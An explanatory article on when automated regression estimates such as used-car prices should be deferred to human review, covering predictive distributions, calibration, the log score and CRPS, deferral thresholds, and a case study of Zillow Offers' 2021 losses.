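# Deferring uncertain automated estimates to human review: point estimates, predictive distributions and the limits of Gaussian uncertainty

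## Estimates, predictive distributions and the option of human review

Regression is the branch of statistics and machine learning that estimates a quantity, called the target, from other facts about a case, called the inputs. For example, it can estimate a car's resale price from its model, age and mileage, or a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand. Most regression models return a point estimate, a single number with no indication of how far off it may be, and many businesses let software act on that number without human review. Alternatively, the software can handle some cases and send the others to a person. This is called deferral, or sometimes rejection or abstention. The automation rate is the share of cases that the model handles alone.

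Used-car pricing is a real example. *TabResFlow* (Madhusudhanan, Yalavarthi and colleagues, 2025) presents work with Volkswagen Financial Services on a model for this task, and describes the same approach of automating the prices with low uncertainty and deferring the rest to human review. Suppose a dealer's model estimates the price of two cars at 20,000 euros each. One is a common hatchback, and the model gives its price a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 1,000 euros. The other is a rare convertible with a standard deviation of 4,000 euros. For each car, the dealer can make an offer based on the estimate or pay an expert to inspect it first. The point estimates are equal, so they give no reason to treat the cars differently.

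Rubi and Katz (2026) point out in *Selective Prediction Intervals* that radiologists who estimate bone age with a model face much the same choice. The radiologist has to write down a value, but needs a range to answer the clinical question of whether that value is consistent with the child's actual age. Some X-rays should be read manually because of an odd pose or a rare condition.

### From one number to a distribution

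Cars with identical inputs can sell for different prices. Suppose five convertibles of the same model, age and mileage sell for 17,000, 18,000, 18,000, 19,000 and 28,000 euros. The mean, or average, is 20,000 euros. The median, or middle value, is 18,000 euros. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root is the standard deviation, which is about 4,050 euros here.

The best point estimate depends on the loss, the rule that turns an error into a penalty. The mean gives the lowest average squared error, and the median gives the lowest average absolute error. For the five prices, the median of 18,000 euros is off by 2,400 euros on average, while the mean of 20,000 is off by 3,200. Two models trained on the same sales with different losses can therefore each give the best estimate for their loss and still differ by 2,000 euros.

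The conditional distribution of the target is how it varies among cases with the same inputs. Pooling every car on the lot gives the marginal distribution, which is usually much wider. Nobody observes the conditional distribution directly, because each car sells only once. A predictive distribution is a model's estimate of the conditional distribution, giving the probabilities of all possible values of the target for one case.

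There are several ways to describe such a distribution. The cumulative distribution function F gives, for any price u, the probability that the car sells for u or less. The density is the slope of F, measured in probability per euro, and is high around the more likely prices. A quantile is the price that corresponds to a given cumulative probability, so the car has a 5% chance of selling at or below the 5% quantile. The central 90% interval lies between the 5% and 95% quantiles. F also gives tail probabilities. The chance that the car sells for 18,000 euros or less is F(18,000), and the chance that it sells for more is 1 − F(18,000).

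If the two cars' predictive distributions are Gaussian, that is, have the symmetric bell shape of the normal distribution, the mean and standard deviation fix everything else:

| | Hatchback | Convertible |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (euros) | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Standard deviation (euros) | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Central 50% interval | 19,326 to 20,674 | 17,302 to 22,698 |
| Central 90% interval | 18,355 to 21,645 | 13,421 to 26,579 |
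| Chance of selling below 18,000 | 2.3% | 30.9% |
| Chance that the estimate is off by more than 2,000 | 4.6% | 61.7% |

A dealer who can live with an error of 2,000 euros would probably price the hatchback automatically and pay someone to look at the convertible. An uncertainty score is any single number that a system computes from the predictive distribution to rank cases in this way. Examples include the standard deviation, the width of the 90% interval and the chance of a large error.

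The bell shape is an assumption, and it does not fit the five convertible sales above well, because it puts half of the probability below 20,000 euros and four of the five cars sold for less. A common design, the Gaussian head, makes this assumption for every case, because it outputs only a mean and a variance. Newer models for tabular data are less restricted. TabPFN, a pretrained model, gives a probability for each bin of a grid of values, and its competitor TabICLv2 gives many quantiles. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) observe in *ScoringBench* that the prevailing benchmarks judge these models almost entirely on their point estimates, so they largely fail to test the part of the output that a dealer would need for deferral.

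### Calibration and sharpness

A predictive distribution is an estimate and can be wrong. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. With a calibrated model, about 90% of cars sell for a price inside their 90% intervals, and about 30% of the cars given a 30% chance of selling below 18,000 euros sell below that price.

A standard check is to evaluate each car's predictive cumulative distribution function, F, at the actual price. If the hatchback sells for 21,000 euros, one standard deviation above the mean, then F(21,000) is 0.84. Over many cars, these values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many values near 0 and 1 mean the distributions are too narrow, and too many near 0.5 mean they are too wide.

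Calibration over all cases together is a weak requirement, and a model can meet it and still be nearly useless for deferral. Suppose half the cars on a lot are like the hatchback and half are like the convertible, and a model gives every car the same 90% interval, from 14,874 to 25,126 euros. That interval contains practically all of the hatchback prices and 80% of the convertible prices, which makes 90% overall. But because the interval is the same for every car, the dealer can't use it to tell which cars need an expert.

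What is missing is sharpness, which means how narrow the predictive distributions are. It is a property of the predictions alone, whereas calibration depends on the outcomes too. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed that forecasters should aim for the sharpest distributions they can get subject to calibration, and they ran a simulation to show why checking calibration alone is not enough. In each of 10,000 rounds a computer drew a "current state" from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It then drew an outcome from a normal distribution centred on that state, again with variance 1. The competitors were artificial forecasters, among them these:

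- The ideal forecaster sees the state and issues exactly the distribution that produces the outcome.
- The climatological forecaster ignores the state and issues the marginal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2, every time. The name comes from weather forecasting, where it means quoting the long-run record for the date.
- Hamill's forecaster, after the meteorologist who devised the example, picks one of three flawed distributions at random: one centred half a unit too high, one half a unit too low, and one with the right centre but a variance of 1.69.

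| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% intervals | Average width of the 90% intervals | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |

The intervals of all three forecasters contain close to 90% of the outcomes. The climatological intervals are about 40% wider than the ideal ones, and every distribution that Hamill's forecaster issues is wrong, though the errors happen to cancel. Climatological forecasts are calibrated by construction (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*), but they often lack sharpness. Unlike coverage, the last two columns of the table distinguish the forecasters.

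### Two scores for a whole distribution

A scoring rule takes a predictive distribution and the value that actually occurred and returns a penalty. The rule is strictly proper if reporting the distribution a forecaster believes gives a lower expected penalty than reporting any other. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) review the theory in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. The condition matters because it is easy to invent a rule that fails it. For instance, a penalty on interval width alone would favour intervals that are far too narrow.

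The log score is the negative logarithm of the density that the model gave to the true value. It goes back to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good, and machine learning papers usually call it the negative log-likelihood. For a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a true value y, it comes to

ln(σ√(2π)) + (y − μ)² / (2σ²).

If the hatchback sells for 21,000 euros, the first term is ln(2,507) = 7.83, the second is 0.5, and the log score is their sum, 8.33. If the dealer counted in thousands of euros, the same prediction would score 1.42, because the density would be per thousand euros. So only differences between models' scores on the same cases, in the same units, are informative. A smaller σ lowers the first term but raises the second whenever the estimate misses.

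The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, comes from work by Matheson and Winkler in 1976. It compares the cumulative distribution function with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the true value:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(u) − 1{y ≤ u})² du,

where 1{y ≤ u} equals 1 if y is at most u and 0 otherwise. A perfect prediction would put all its probability on y and score zero. For a Gaussian there is a closed formula, which Dombry and Zaoui (2025), in *Distributional regression with reject option*, give as

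CRPS = σ ( z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ), with z = (y − μ)/σ,

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and the density of the standard normal distribution. For the hatchback at 21,000 euros, z is 1. The bracket is then 0.683 + 0.484 − 0.564 = 0.602, and the CRPS is 602 euros.

The CRPS also equals the average distance between the true value and a random draw from the predictive distribution, minus half the average distance between two independent draws. For the hatchback, these terms are 1,167 and 564 euros, and their difference is 602 euros when calculated from the unrounded values. If the model had given only the point estimate of 20,000 euros, all draws would be identical and the CRPS would be the absolute error, 1,000 euros. The CRPS therefore puts point estimates and predictive distributions on the same scale, in the target's units.

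The log score penalizes large misses much more heavily than the CRPS does. If the hatchback had sold for 15,000 euros, five standard deviations below the estimate, its CRPS would have been 4,436 euros, close to the absolute error of 5,000. Its log score would have been 20.3, with most of that coming from the squared term. A handful of such cars can therefore determine which of two models has the better average log score. Gneiting and colleagues recommend the CRPS as the more robust choice for this reason, but a dealer who is worried about such cars might prefer the log score's harsher penalty.

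A model that matched the true conditional distributions would rank first under either score in the long run. But Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper scores can rank imperfect models differently, even with unlimited data. Landsgesell and colleagues found that the ranking of models across 101 regression datasets changed with the choice of score.

### Scatter and ignorance

A pricing model's estimate can be wrong for two different reasons. The first is that cars with identical inputs still sell at different prices, as the five convertibles did. Researchers call this variation aleatoric uncertainty. More sales records of the same kind help measure it but don't remove it. It does depend on which inputs the model uses. If the convertible that sold for 28,000 euros had been fully restored, and the model's inputs leave out restorations, then part of the variation comes from missing information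 that an expert inspecting the car can see.

The other reason is epistemic uncertainty, which arises when the training examples are too few or too unrepresentative for the model to estimate the conditional distribution properly. More data of the right kind helps reduce this kind of uncertainty.

For squared error the two contributions add up neatly. Write f*(x) for the true conditional mean at inputs x, σ²(x) for the true conditional variance, and f(x) for the model's estimate. The expected squared error is then

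σ²(x) + (f*(x) − f(x))².

Suppose the hatchback is an early electric version, and the model learned its prices from petrol cars. Cars like it sell for 17,000 euros on average, with a standard deviation of 1,000, but the model still predicts 20,000 with a standard deviation of 1,000. The expected squared error is 1,000² + 3,000², and its square root is about 3,160 euros, about three times what the predictive distribution implies. A dealer who accepts every estimate with a small standard deviation without human review will accept this one. Rubi and Katz likewise describe the width of a predicted interval as an aleatoric signal that largely fails to detect epistemic failure.

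The literature on deferral makes a similar distinction. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, separate ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. Novelty rejection is for cases unlike anything in the training data, which may arise from gaps in the data, a broken sensor or a change in the world. Ambiguity rejection is for regions where the model cannot recover the right relationship between inputs and target. This includes both scatter and a model of the wrong form, such as a quadratic curve for a relationship that is not quadratic. The survey groups these two because more data fixes neither. Its categories match aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty only loosely, because it counts a model of the wrong form as ambiguity, while the error from such a model belongs to the second term of the formula above, along with the electric hatchback's.

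### The reject option, and a warning about "coverage"

Deferral began in character recognition. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated the recognition of badly printed characters as a decision problem in which the machine may decline to answer, and sought the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the general tradeoff between errors and rejections. Both papers dealt with classifiers, which choose among a fixed set of labels. Chow's rule, as it is now known, rejects a case when the probability of the most likely label falls below a threshold. As late as 2020, Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui (2020), in *Regression with reject option and application to kNN*, described rejection in regression as "extremely rarely considered". They derived a rule that defers according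 to the conditional variance, which Dombry and Zaoui have since extended to whole predictive distributions.

"Coverage" has two meanings because the subject grew out of two separate literatures. Papers on selective prediction use it for the share of cases that the model answers, while papers on prediction intervals use it for the share of true values that fall inside the intervals. If a model receives 100 cars, defers 30 and prices 70, and 63 of those 70 sell for a price inside their 90% intervals, coverage is 70% in the first sense and 90% in the second. Rubi and Katz, who work on both, always qualify the word. "Automation rate" and "interval coverage" are safer names for the two quantities. The risk-coverage curve, a standard plot of the average error on the automated cases, keeps the older usage, in which "coverage" means the automation rate.

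## Why a single predicted number is overconfident

Training adjusts a regression model to minimize its average loss on cases with known outcomes. Under squared error, the expected loss is the conditional variance plus the squared gap between the estimate and the conditional mean. Training can close the gap, so the model learns the mean, but no change to the estimate can reduce the variance. The lowest attainable loss is 1 million squared euros for the hatchback and 16 million for the convertible, but the best estimate is 20,000 euros for both, so the output does not show the difference in spread.

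Minimizing absolute error gives the median. Raising the estimate by one euro moves it one euro closer to every price above it and one euro farther from every price below it, which reduces the total error only while more than half of the prices lie above the estimate. Here too, a model with a single output cannot represent how widely the prices vary.

Madhusudhanan and colleagues write that point estimation often leads to overconfident predictions. A single number includes no measure of confidence, so the overconfidence comes from how people use it. It takes three separate forms: people act on the number as if it were certain, assume the same average error for easy and hard cases, and expect an estimate that is right on average to break even.

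### Acting as if the estimate were certain

Software that buys a car whenever the estimate exceeds the asking price in effect uses a predictive distribution with all its probability on one value. The log score of such a distribution is infinite unless the car sells for exactly that price. Its CRPS is finite and equals the absolute error, so it can be compared in euros with the CRPS of a full distribution. If prices are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the best point estimate has an expected absolute error of σ√(2/π), about 0.80σ, while the correct distribution has an expected CRPS of σ/√π, about 0.56σ. These are 798 and 564 euros for the hatchback, and 3,192 and 2,257 euros for the convertible. Both forecasts have the same centre, so the whole 29% improvement comes from including the spread.

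A better score doesn't always lead to a better decision. A dealer who pays 19,000 euros for each car loses money on 16% of such hatchbacks and 40% of such convertibles, yet earns 1,000 euros on average from either. If the dealer buys hundreds of each and can absorb the losses, there is little reason to consider the spread. The spread matters to a dealer who can't afford a large loss, who could pay for an inspection before deciding, or for whom errors in one direction cost more than errors in the other.

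### One error figure for every car

Developers usually test a point model on cases they held back from training and report its average error. On a lot with equal numbers of hatchbacks and convertibles, the root mean squared error would be √((1,000² + 4,000²)/2), or about 2,915 euros. That is almost three times the hatchback's standard deviation of 1,000 euros and about three quarters of the convertible's 4,000. A dealer who attaches "give or take 2,915 euros" to every estimate is too cautious about the hatchbacks and overconfident about the convertibles.

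House valuations show a similar gap. Zillow, an American property website, publishes an automated valuation called the Zestimate. Zillow's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2021, gives a median error of 2.65% for homes listed for sale and 7.26% for homes off the market, so half of the homes in each group had larger errors. Zillow resold homes for an average of $387,600 that year. On a home worth that much, the median errors come to about $10,300 and $28,100.

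### Unbiased estimates that lose money

Suppose the dealer has to quote a guaranteed price, and loses 3 euros for each euro the quote is too high and 1 euro for each euro it is too low. Raising the quote by one euro then costs 3 euros if the car sells for less and saves 1 euro if it sells for more. These balance when the chance of selling for less is one in four, so the best quote is the 25% quantile, which is 19,326 euros for the hatchback and 17,302 euros for the convertible. Quoting the mean of 20,000 euros for the convertible instead raises the expected cost from about 5,080 to 6,380 euros. A developer could train a point model to predict the 25% quantile directly, but would have to retrain it whenever the costs changed, and one quantile still doesn't give the spread.

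Even when overestimates and underestimates cost the same, a buyer can lose money because the seller decides which offers to accept. If a house is worth 100 and a model offers 90 or 110 with equal probability, the average offer is 100, so the model is unbiased. But the owner knows what the house is worth and sells only for 100 or more, so the buyer overpays by 10 on every purchase. A test over all offers would show an average error of zero, because it would include the low offers that owners refuse.

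The obvious remedy is to offer less. How well that works depends on the owners, since one who values a quick sale may accept less than the house is worth. The next table shows this for a house worth 100 when the model's errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10.

| Lowest price the owner accepts | Reduction applied to every offer | Share of offers accepted | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
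| 100 | 0 | 50% | 108.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 16% | 105.3 |
| 90 | 0 | 84% | 102.9 |
| 90 | 10 | 50% | 98.0 |

If owners insist on full value, the reduction mostly leaves the buyer with fewer houses, and the buyer still overpays for those it gets. Buying can become profitable only if owners will accept less than full value for a quick sale. Profit also depends on the spread. If the standard deviation in the last row were 20 instead of 10, the average price would be 106 instead of 98, turning a gain of 2 per house into a loss of 6. A buyer who knew which houses had the larger spread could have them inspected before making an offer.

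Buyers can overpay even when the owner doesn't know the value. If two buyers make unbiased offers with independent errors and the owner accepts the higher one, the winner overpays by 0.56 standard deviations on average.

Companies that make fast cash offers for homes, known as iBuyers, face this problem. In *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020) found that iBuyers operate in markets where houses sell easily and automated valuations have low error. They suggest that fast offers miss features that are hard to capture in an algorithm. This results in adverse selection, where the owners who accept are disproportionately those whose houses the algorithm has overvalued. iBuyers also skip a thorough inspection and rely on what sellers report about their own homes, which *iBuyer vs Agent* (Zhang, Lu and Gui) identifies as another source of the problem.

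### Zillow Offers

Zillow ran one of these businesses, Zillow Offers, for about three and a half years. It bought homes directly from owners, made repairs and resold them. On Zillow's third-quarter earnings call (2021), chief executive Rich Barton said the plan depended on forecasting prices accurately three to six months ahead. The target was to stay within two percentage points of breaking even. On 2 November 2021 the board decided to close the business.

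Press accounts and teaching materials give different figures for the loss. Michigan Public (2021) reported that the programme lost about $304 million in the third quarter, while Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021) gave $422 million for the division that contained it. A business-school case by Lichtendahl and Boatright (2022), *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"*, puts the losses in 2021 at roughly $500 million. Zillow's annual report and its quarterly accounts, Zillow's *Reported Consolidated Results*, explain most of the discrepancy:

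| | Third quarter of 2021 | Full year 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Homes sold | 3,032 | 15,436 |
| Average selling price | $386,772 | $387,600 |
| Write-down of homes | $304.4 million | $407.9 million |
| Pre-tax loss of the Homes division | $421.6 million | $881.5 million |

The $304 million is a write-down, an accounting charge for homes that Zillow expected to resell for less than they had cost. The division's $881.5 million loss also includes marketing, staff, software and interest. Write-downs account for less than half of it, so the full loss is a poor measure of forecast error.

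The homes Zillow sold in the third quarter made an average profit of $7,081 each after renovation, holding, selling and interest costs. That was 1.8% of the selling price, which was within the target. The losses were on the homes it still held. Michigan Public reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the quarter, and it held 9,790 at the end of September. Allowing for sales, it must have started July with about 3,140, so its stock tripled in three months. The write-down averaged about $31,000 for each of the 9,790 homes.

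Fortune (2022) describes one home on which Zillow lost money. Zillow bought it for $350,000, relisted it almost immediately for $366,000 and sold it three months later for $329,000, a loss of 6% of the purchase price before closing and holding costs. A single house picked by a journalist can't show how common such losses were, but it does show how little room for error a two-point margin leaves.

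The write-down was itself a forecast. In its press release of 2 November 2021, Zillow also forecast another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter. The full-year figure leaves only about $104 million of write-downs for that quarter, and Zillow's fourth-quarter results confirmed that inventory losses were lower than expected. The November forecast was therefore too pessimistic, after Zillow had been too optimistic in the summer.

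### How well the complaints fit

Barton said Zillow had tested its plan on historical data and in simulations, so the company had some idea of how far its forecasts could miss, but the range it expected was much too narrow. The return on homes was 576 basis points above breakeven in the second quarter, and the company expected it to fall to between 500 and 700 basis points below breakeven in the fourth. Barton told investors that "our observed error rate has been far more volatile than we ever expected possible".

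Independent mistakes about individual homes can't explain a swing of more than ten percentage points. Even if Zillow's forecast for each home had a standard deviation of 10%, the average of 3,032 independent errors would have a standard deviation of only 0.18%. The errors must have had a shared cause, such as a wrong forecast for the whole market, a bias in which sellers accepted Zillow's offers, or a change in buying policy. Fortune (2021), citing Bank of America, reported that the market did slow, with year-on-year growth in sales of homes priced between $250,000 and $500,000 falling from 48% in May 2021 to about 3% by early November. Sending the most unusual houses to a human appraiser would have done little about a shared error. A predictive distribution that allowed for one would have been wide for every home, which is a reason to buy fewer homes.

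The complaint about average errors fits Zillow's case better, though only indirectly. According to Zillow's *Q3 2021 iBuyer Report*, iBuyers typically buy off-market homes. The Zestimate's median error for those homes was 7.26%, so the 2.65% figure would have been a poor guide to iBuyers' risk. But neither figure measures the accuracy of Zillow's offers, which also had to allow for several months of price changes.

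Selection by sellers probably played some part. Barton said that only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer went on to sell to Zillow. If those sellers owned the most overvalued tenth of the homes, and the errors were Gaussian, Zillow would have overpaid by about 1.75 standard deviations on average. That is an extreme case, since many owners must have accepted or refused for reasons unrelated to the model's error, such as a need to move quickly. Amit Seru, who co-wrote *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, was not surprised by Zillow's failure, according to Stanford GSB, the business school where he works. The paper's data ended in 2018, however, so they support the mechanism but can't measure its effect on Zillow in 2021.

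### Growth targets as a rival explanation

Another reading is that Zillow's pace of buying mattered more than the quality of its forecasts. Barton said the business would become consistently profitable only at scale, which gave the company a strong reason to grow quickly. Its finance chief, Allen Parker, told investors they had "overestimated our ability to quickly scale operations". Zillow had already stopped signing new purchase contracts in October because it couldn't renovate homes fast enough. Such delays make forecasting harder, because the company has to predict sale prices further ahead. In its annual report, Zillow listed both capacity constraints and unpredictable prices among its reasons for closing the business, and in the April 2022 shareholder letter Barton added low returns and the small share of customers served.

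RealTrends' *iBuyer market share surged in Q3 2021* compared net profit or loss per home sold and found that Zillow's competitors Opendoor and Offerpad improved in 2021 while Zillow got worse, even without the $304 million write-down. Zillow's accounts show that its Homes division's loss, excluding the write-down and share-based pay, rose from about $20,000 per home sold in the first half of the year to $32,000 in the third quarter. But this measure makes a company look worse when it buys quickly, because it divides the cost of acquiring 9,680 homes by the 3,032 that Zillow sold. The comparison therefore supports the view that growth was a problem, but it is little evidence of the quality of anyone's forecasts. Opendoor's better year doesn't prove that its pricing was sound. Bloomberg Law's *Opendoor’s $39 Million Investor Settlement Gets Final Court Nod* (2026) reports that in January 2026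 a judge approved the company's settlement of claims that it had misled investors about its pricing algorithm.

The growth explanation seems at least as strong as the forecasting one, and the two are hard to separate. A 7% forecast error that causes a bad quarter on 3,000 homes can end the business on 10,000. Zillow's managers underestimated how far prices could differ from the forecasts when they decided how many homes to buy.

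Zillow's totals and averages don't show how much each cause contributed. Working that out would require the forecast, the offer and the eventual price for each home, including homes whose owners refused the offer. With those records, one could check whether the homes that lost money had wider predictive distributions from the start, and whether human reviewers would have identified them. The available figures are good evidence that underestimating forecast error is expensive, but they aren't evidence that deferring to human review would have saved the business.

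### Is an average test error enough?

A defender of point models could reply that sensible users always know a model's test error, and that publishing an estimate with that error is honest enough. This is right for the lot as a whole. On the lot with equal numbers of hatchbacks and convertibles, about 33% of estimates miss by more than 2,000 euros. The dealer can use that figure to compare two models or to decide whether to automate pricing at all. It also helps the dealer set aside money for mistakes, provided the errors don't all go the same way at once, as they seem to have done at Zillow.

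But the 33% is an average across the lot, and the chance of such a miss is 4.6% for a hatchback and 61.7% for a convertible. A dealer who can have experts review half the cars can't use the average to decide which half. Choosing at random leaves a root mean squared error of about 2,915 euros on the automated half. Choosing the convertibles lowers it to 1,000 euros, with the same point estimates and the same workload for the experts.

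The defence holds when all cases are about equally hard, because the average error then describes each of them. It also gets stronger if the developer reports errors separately for different kinds of case, as Zillow does for listed and off-market homes. A dealer with separate test errors for hatchbacks and convertibles could choose the right cars to inspect. But that dealer would be using an estimate of spread that depends on the inputs, rather than a single number and one average error.

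## Which cases to defer

For each car, the dealer can act on the model's estimate or pay for an inspection, and should choose whichever costs less on average. Let ℓ(a, y) be the loss from estimating a when the car sells for y, and let c be the cost of a review in the same units. We assume that c is fixed and includes the cost of any errors the reviewer makes.

If the dealer automates a car with inputs x, the best possible estimate has an expected loss of

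r*(x) = minₐ E[ℓ(a, Y) | x],

where Y is the unknown price and the average is over the conditional distribution. If the dealer defers the car, the loss is c. The decision on one car doesn't affect the cost of any other, so the dealer minimizes the total by taking the smaller of the two numbers every time. The rule is therefore to defer a car when r*(x) is greater than c.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states this rule for any loss, but only for targets with a finite set of labels. Chow's rule is the special case where the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, because the lowest expected loss is then 1 minus the probability of the most likely label. The same argument works for prices.

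A real model's estimate f(x) is rarely the best possible one. Franc and colleagues show that the same kind of threshold is optimal for any fixed model, as long as it applies to that model's own expected loss. For the electric hatchback that the model overpriced by 3,000 euros, the expected squared error is 10 million squared euros, of which the conditional variance makes up only 1 million. *Conformalized Selective Regression* (2024) criticizes earlier methods for looking mainly at the conditional variance and neglecting the model's bias. One remedy is to estimate the whole expected loss directly. *When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this by averaging the model's squared errors on cases held back from training, with the most weight on the cases most similar to the new one.

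*Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) proposes a rule that counts only the loss in excess of what the best possible predictor would incur. The electric hatchback would go to review because its excess loss is 9 million. The rare convertible would not, provided the model has learned its price distribution correctly, because nobody could do better from the same inputs. This rule makes sense when the reviewer has no more information than the model. An expert who can see that a convertible has been restored has more, so the ordinary rule suits the dealer better.

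### Thresholds for squared error and the CRPS

Under squared error, the lowest expected loss is the conditional variance σ²(x), so the rule is to defer when σ²(x) > c. Denis and colleagues derived this rule. The cost c is now in squared euros, so it is easier to set by asking how large an error would be as bad as paying for a review. If the answer is 2,000 euros, c is 4 million, and the dealer defers every car with a standard deviation above 2,000 euros. The dealer therefore automates the hatchback, whose variance is 1 million, and defers the convertible, whose variance is 16 million.

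The CRPS takes one more step. Fix a price u, and suppose the car sells for u or less with probability F(u). If the model gives this event probability p, the expected squared difference between p and the outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if not) is

F(u)(1 − p)² + (1 − F(u))p².

This is smallest when p equals F(u), and its value is then F(u)(1 − F(u)). Adding up over all prices gives the lowest expected CRPS:

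Ent(F) = ∫ F(u)(1 − F(u)) du.

Dombry and Zaoui call this the entropy of the CRPS and prove that the best rule is to defer a case when the entropy exceeds c. The integrand is close to zero at values that the car's price will almost certainly exceed or fall short of, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at the median. The entropy therefore measures how wide the range of plausible prices is. It is in euros, so the dealer can compare it directly with a cost.

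Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules*, work out the lowest expected loss under several scores when the predictive distribution is Gaussian. With absolute error added, the results for the two cars are:

| Loss | Lowest expected loss | Hatchback | Convertible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | σ² | 1,000,000 | 16,000,000 |
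| Absolute error | σ√(2/π) | 798 | 3,192 |
| CRPS | σ/√π | 564 | 2,257 |
| Log score | ½ ln(2πeσ²) | 8.33 | 9.71 |

All four increase with σ. If every predictive distribution is Gaussian, they rank the cars in the same order. A dealer who can inspect a fixed number of cars would then inspect the same ones under any of them. The log score is hard to compare with a price because its values depend on the units.

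Variance and CRPS entropy can rank cases differently when the predictive distributions have different shapes. Suppose one car sells for 20,000 euros with probability 95% and for 30,000 with probability 5%, because it may be a rare edition. Another sells for 20,000 or 23,000 with equal probability. The first has the larger variance, 4.75 million against 2.25 million, because squaring gives a lot of weight to the rare 10,000-euro difference. But it has the smaller CRPS entropy, 475 euros against 750. A dealer who can inspect only one car would choose the first under squared error and the second under the CRPS.

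### Matching the score to the loss

The choice of loss function can reverse which of two cases is deferred first, even when both have bell-shaped predictive distributions. Suppose one car has an expected price of 10,000 euros with a standard deviation of 1,000 euros, and another has an expected price of 50,000 euros with a standard deviation of 2,500 euros.

| | Car at 10,000 euros | Car at 50,000 euros |
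|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected squared error (squared euros) | 1,000,000 | 6,250,000 |
| Standard deviation as a share of the price | 10% | 5% |
| Lowest expected squared relative error (approximate) | 0.010 | 0.0025 |
| Car to review first under squared error | | ✓ |
| Car to review first under relative error | ✓ | |

Relative error also changes the best estimate. Dividing by the sale price penalizes overestimates of low prices especially heavily, so the best estimate for the first car is about 9,800 euros instead of 10,000.

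Whether to measure error in euros or as a percentage depends on the application. A dealer who buys cars with its own money loses euros, and an inspection costs about the same for cheap and expensive cars, so an error in euros is the natural choice. A website that people judge by its percentage errors would do better to review the cheaper car. Ranking cars by standard deviation just because the software outputs one, and then reporting the result as an average percentage error, would be a mistake.

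Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, reach the same conclusion for classifiers. They argue that no single uncertainty score is best for every purpose, and show in theory and in experiments that a score for deferral should ideally be derived from the loss used in the evaluation. A different score did best at detecting inputs unlike the training data. Benchmarks that rank one score as the best are therefore of limited use to someone with a different loss.

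### Setting the threshold by price, budget or target

The dealer could set the threshold in three ways. It could put a price on each review. It could fix the share of cars to defer, such as 30%, and minimize the average error on the rest. Or it could cap the average error and automate as many cars as possible within that cap. Franc and colleagues prove that all three lead to the same strategy of automating the cases whose expected loss is below some threshold. This is because if the dealer automated a car with a high expected loss while deferring one with a lower expected loss, swapping them would reduce the error without changing the number of reviews.

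When many cases have the same expected loss, the dealer may be able to automate only some of them. Suppose half the cars are like the hatchback and half like the convertible, and the target is an average squared error of 2 million. Automating only the hatchbacks gives an average of 1 million. The dealer can also automate about 7% of the convertibles before the average reaches 2 million, and can choose them at random because they all have the same expected loss.

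Researchers disagree about which number is easiest to supply. In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) argue that a cost is easier to state than a deferral rate, and they let the cost differ from case to case. If only one specialist could inspect the convertible, and the review cost the equivalent of 20 million squared euros, the dealer should keep the automated estimate, because its variance of 16 million is lower than that cost. Denis and colleagues object that a cost is difficult to interpret and does not control the number of deferrals. Franc and colleagues add that a cost is hard to set when errors and reviews are measured in different units, such as squared euros and hours of an inspector's time.

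A price suits a dealer who can hire inspectors by the hour, while a dealer with two inspectors on salary is better served by a budget. The two rules behave differently when the mix of cars changes. If a delivery consists entirely of convertibles, a price of 4 million sends all of them to review, which may be more than the inspectors can handle. A budget of 30% would defer only the most uncertain 30% and automate the rest, however uncertain those estimates are.

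To meet a budget, the dealer needs to know how the uncertainty scores are distributed. If the share to defer is ε, the threshold is the score that a fraction 1 − ε of cars fall below. Estimating it requires only the inputs of some additional cars and not their sale prices, because the model can compute a score for a car that nobody has sold yet. Dombry and Zaoui first estimate the predictive distributions from labelled cases, and then set the threshold from the scores of N unlabelled ones. They prove that the actual deferral rate r satisfies

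E|r − ε| ≤ C/√N,

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on how the data are distributed. In practice, for a budget of 30%, sampling theory gives a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points with 100 unlabelled cars and 1.4 points with 1,000.

Their experiments fit this well. They used three public datasets, on the toxicity of chemicals to fish, the noise of aerofoils and the strength of concrete, and repeated each test 100 times. With a budget of 50%, the average deferral rates were between 49% and 51%. The standard deviation was 7 points on the toxicity data, which had about 110 unlabelled cases, and 4 points on the aerofoil data, which had about 300. Both are close to what sampling error alone would produce.

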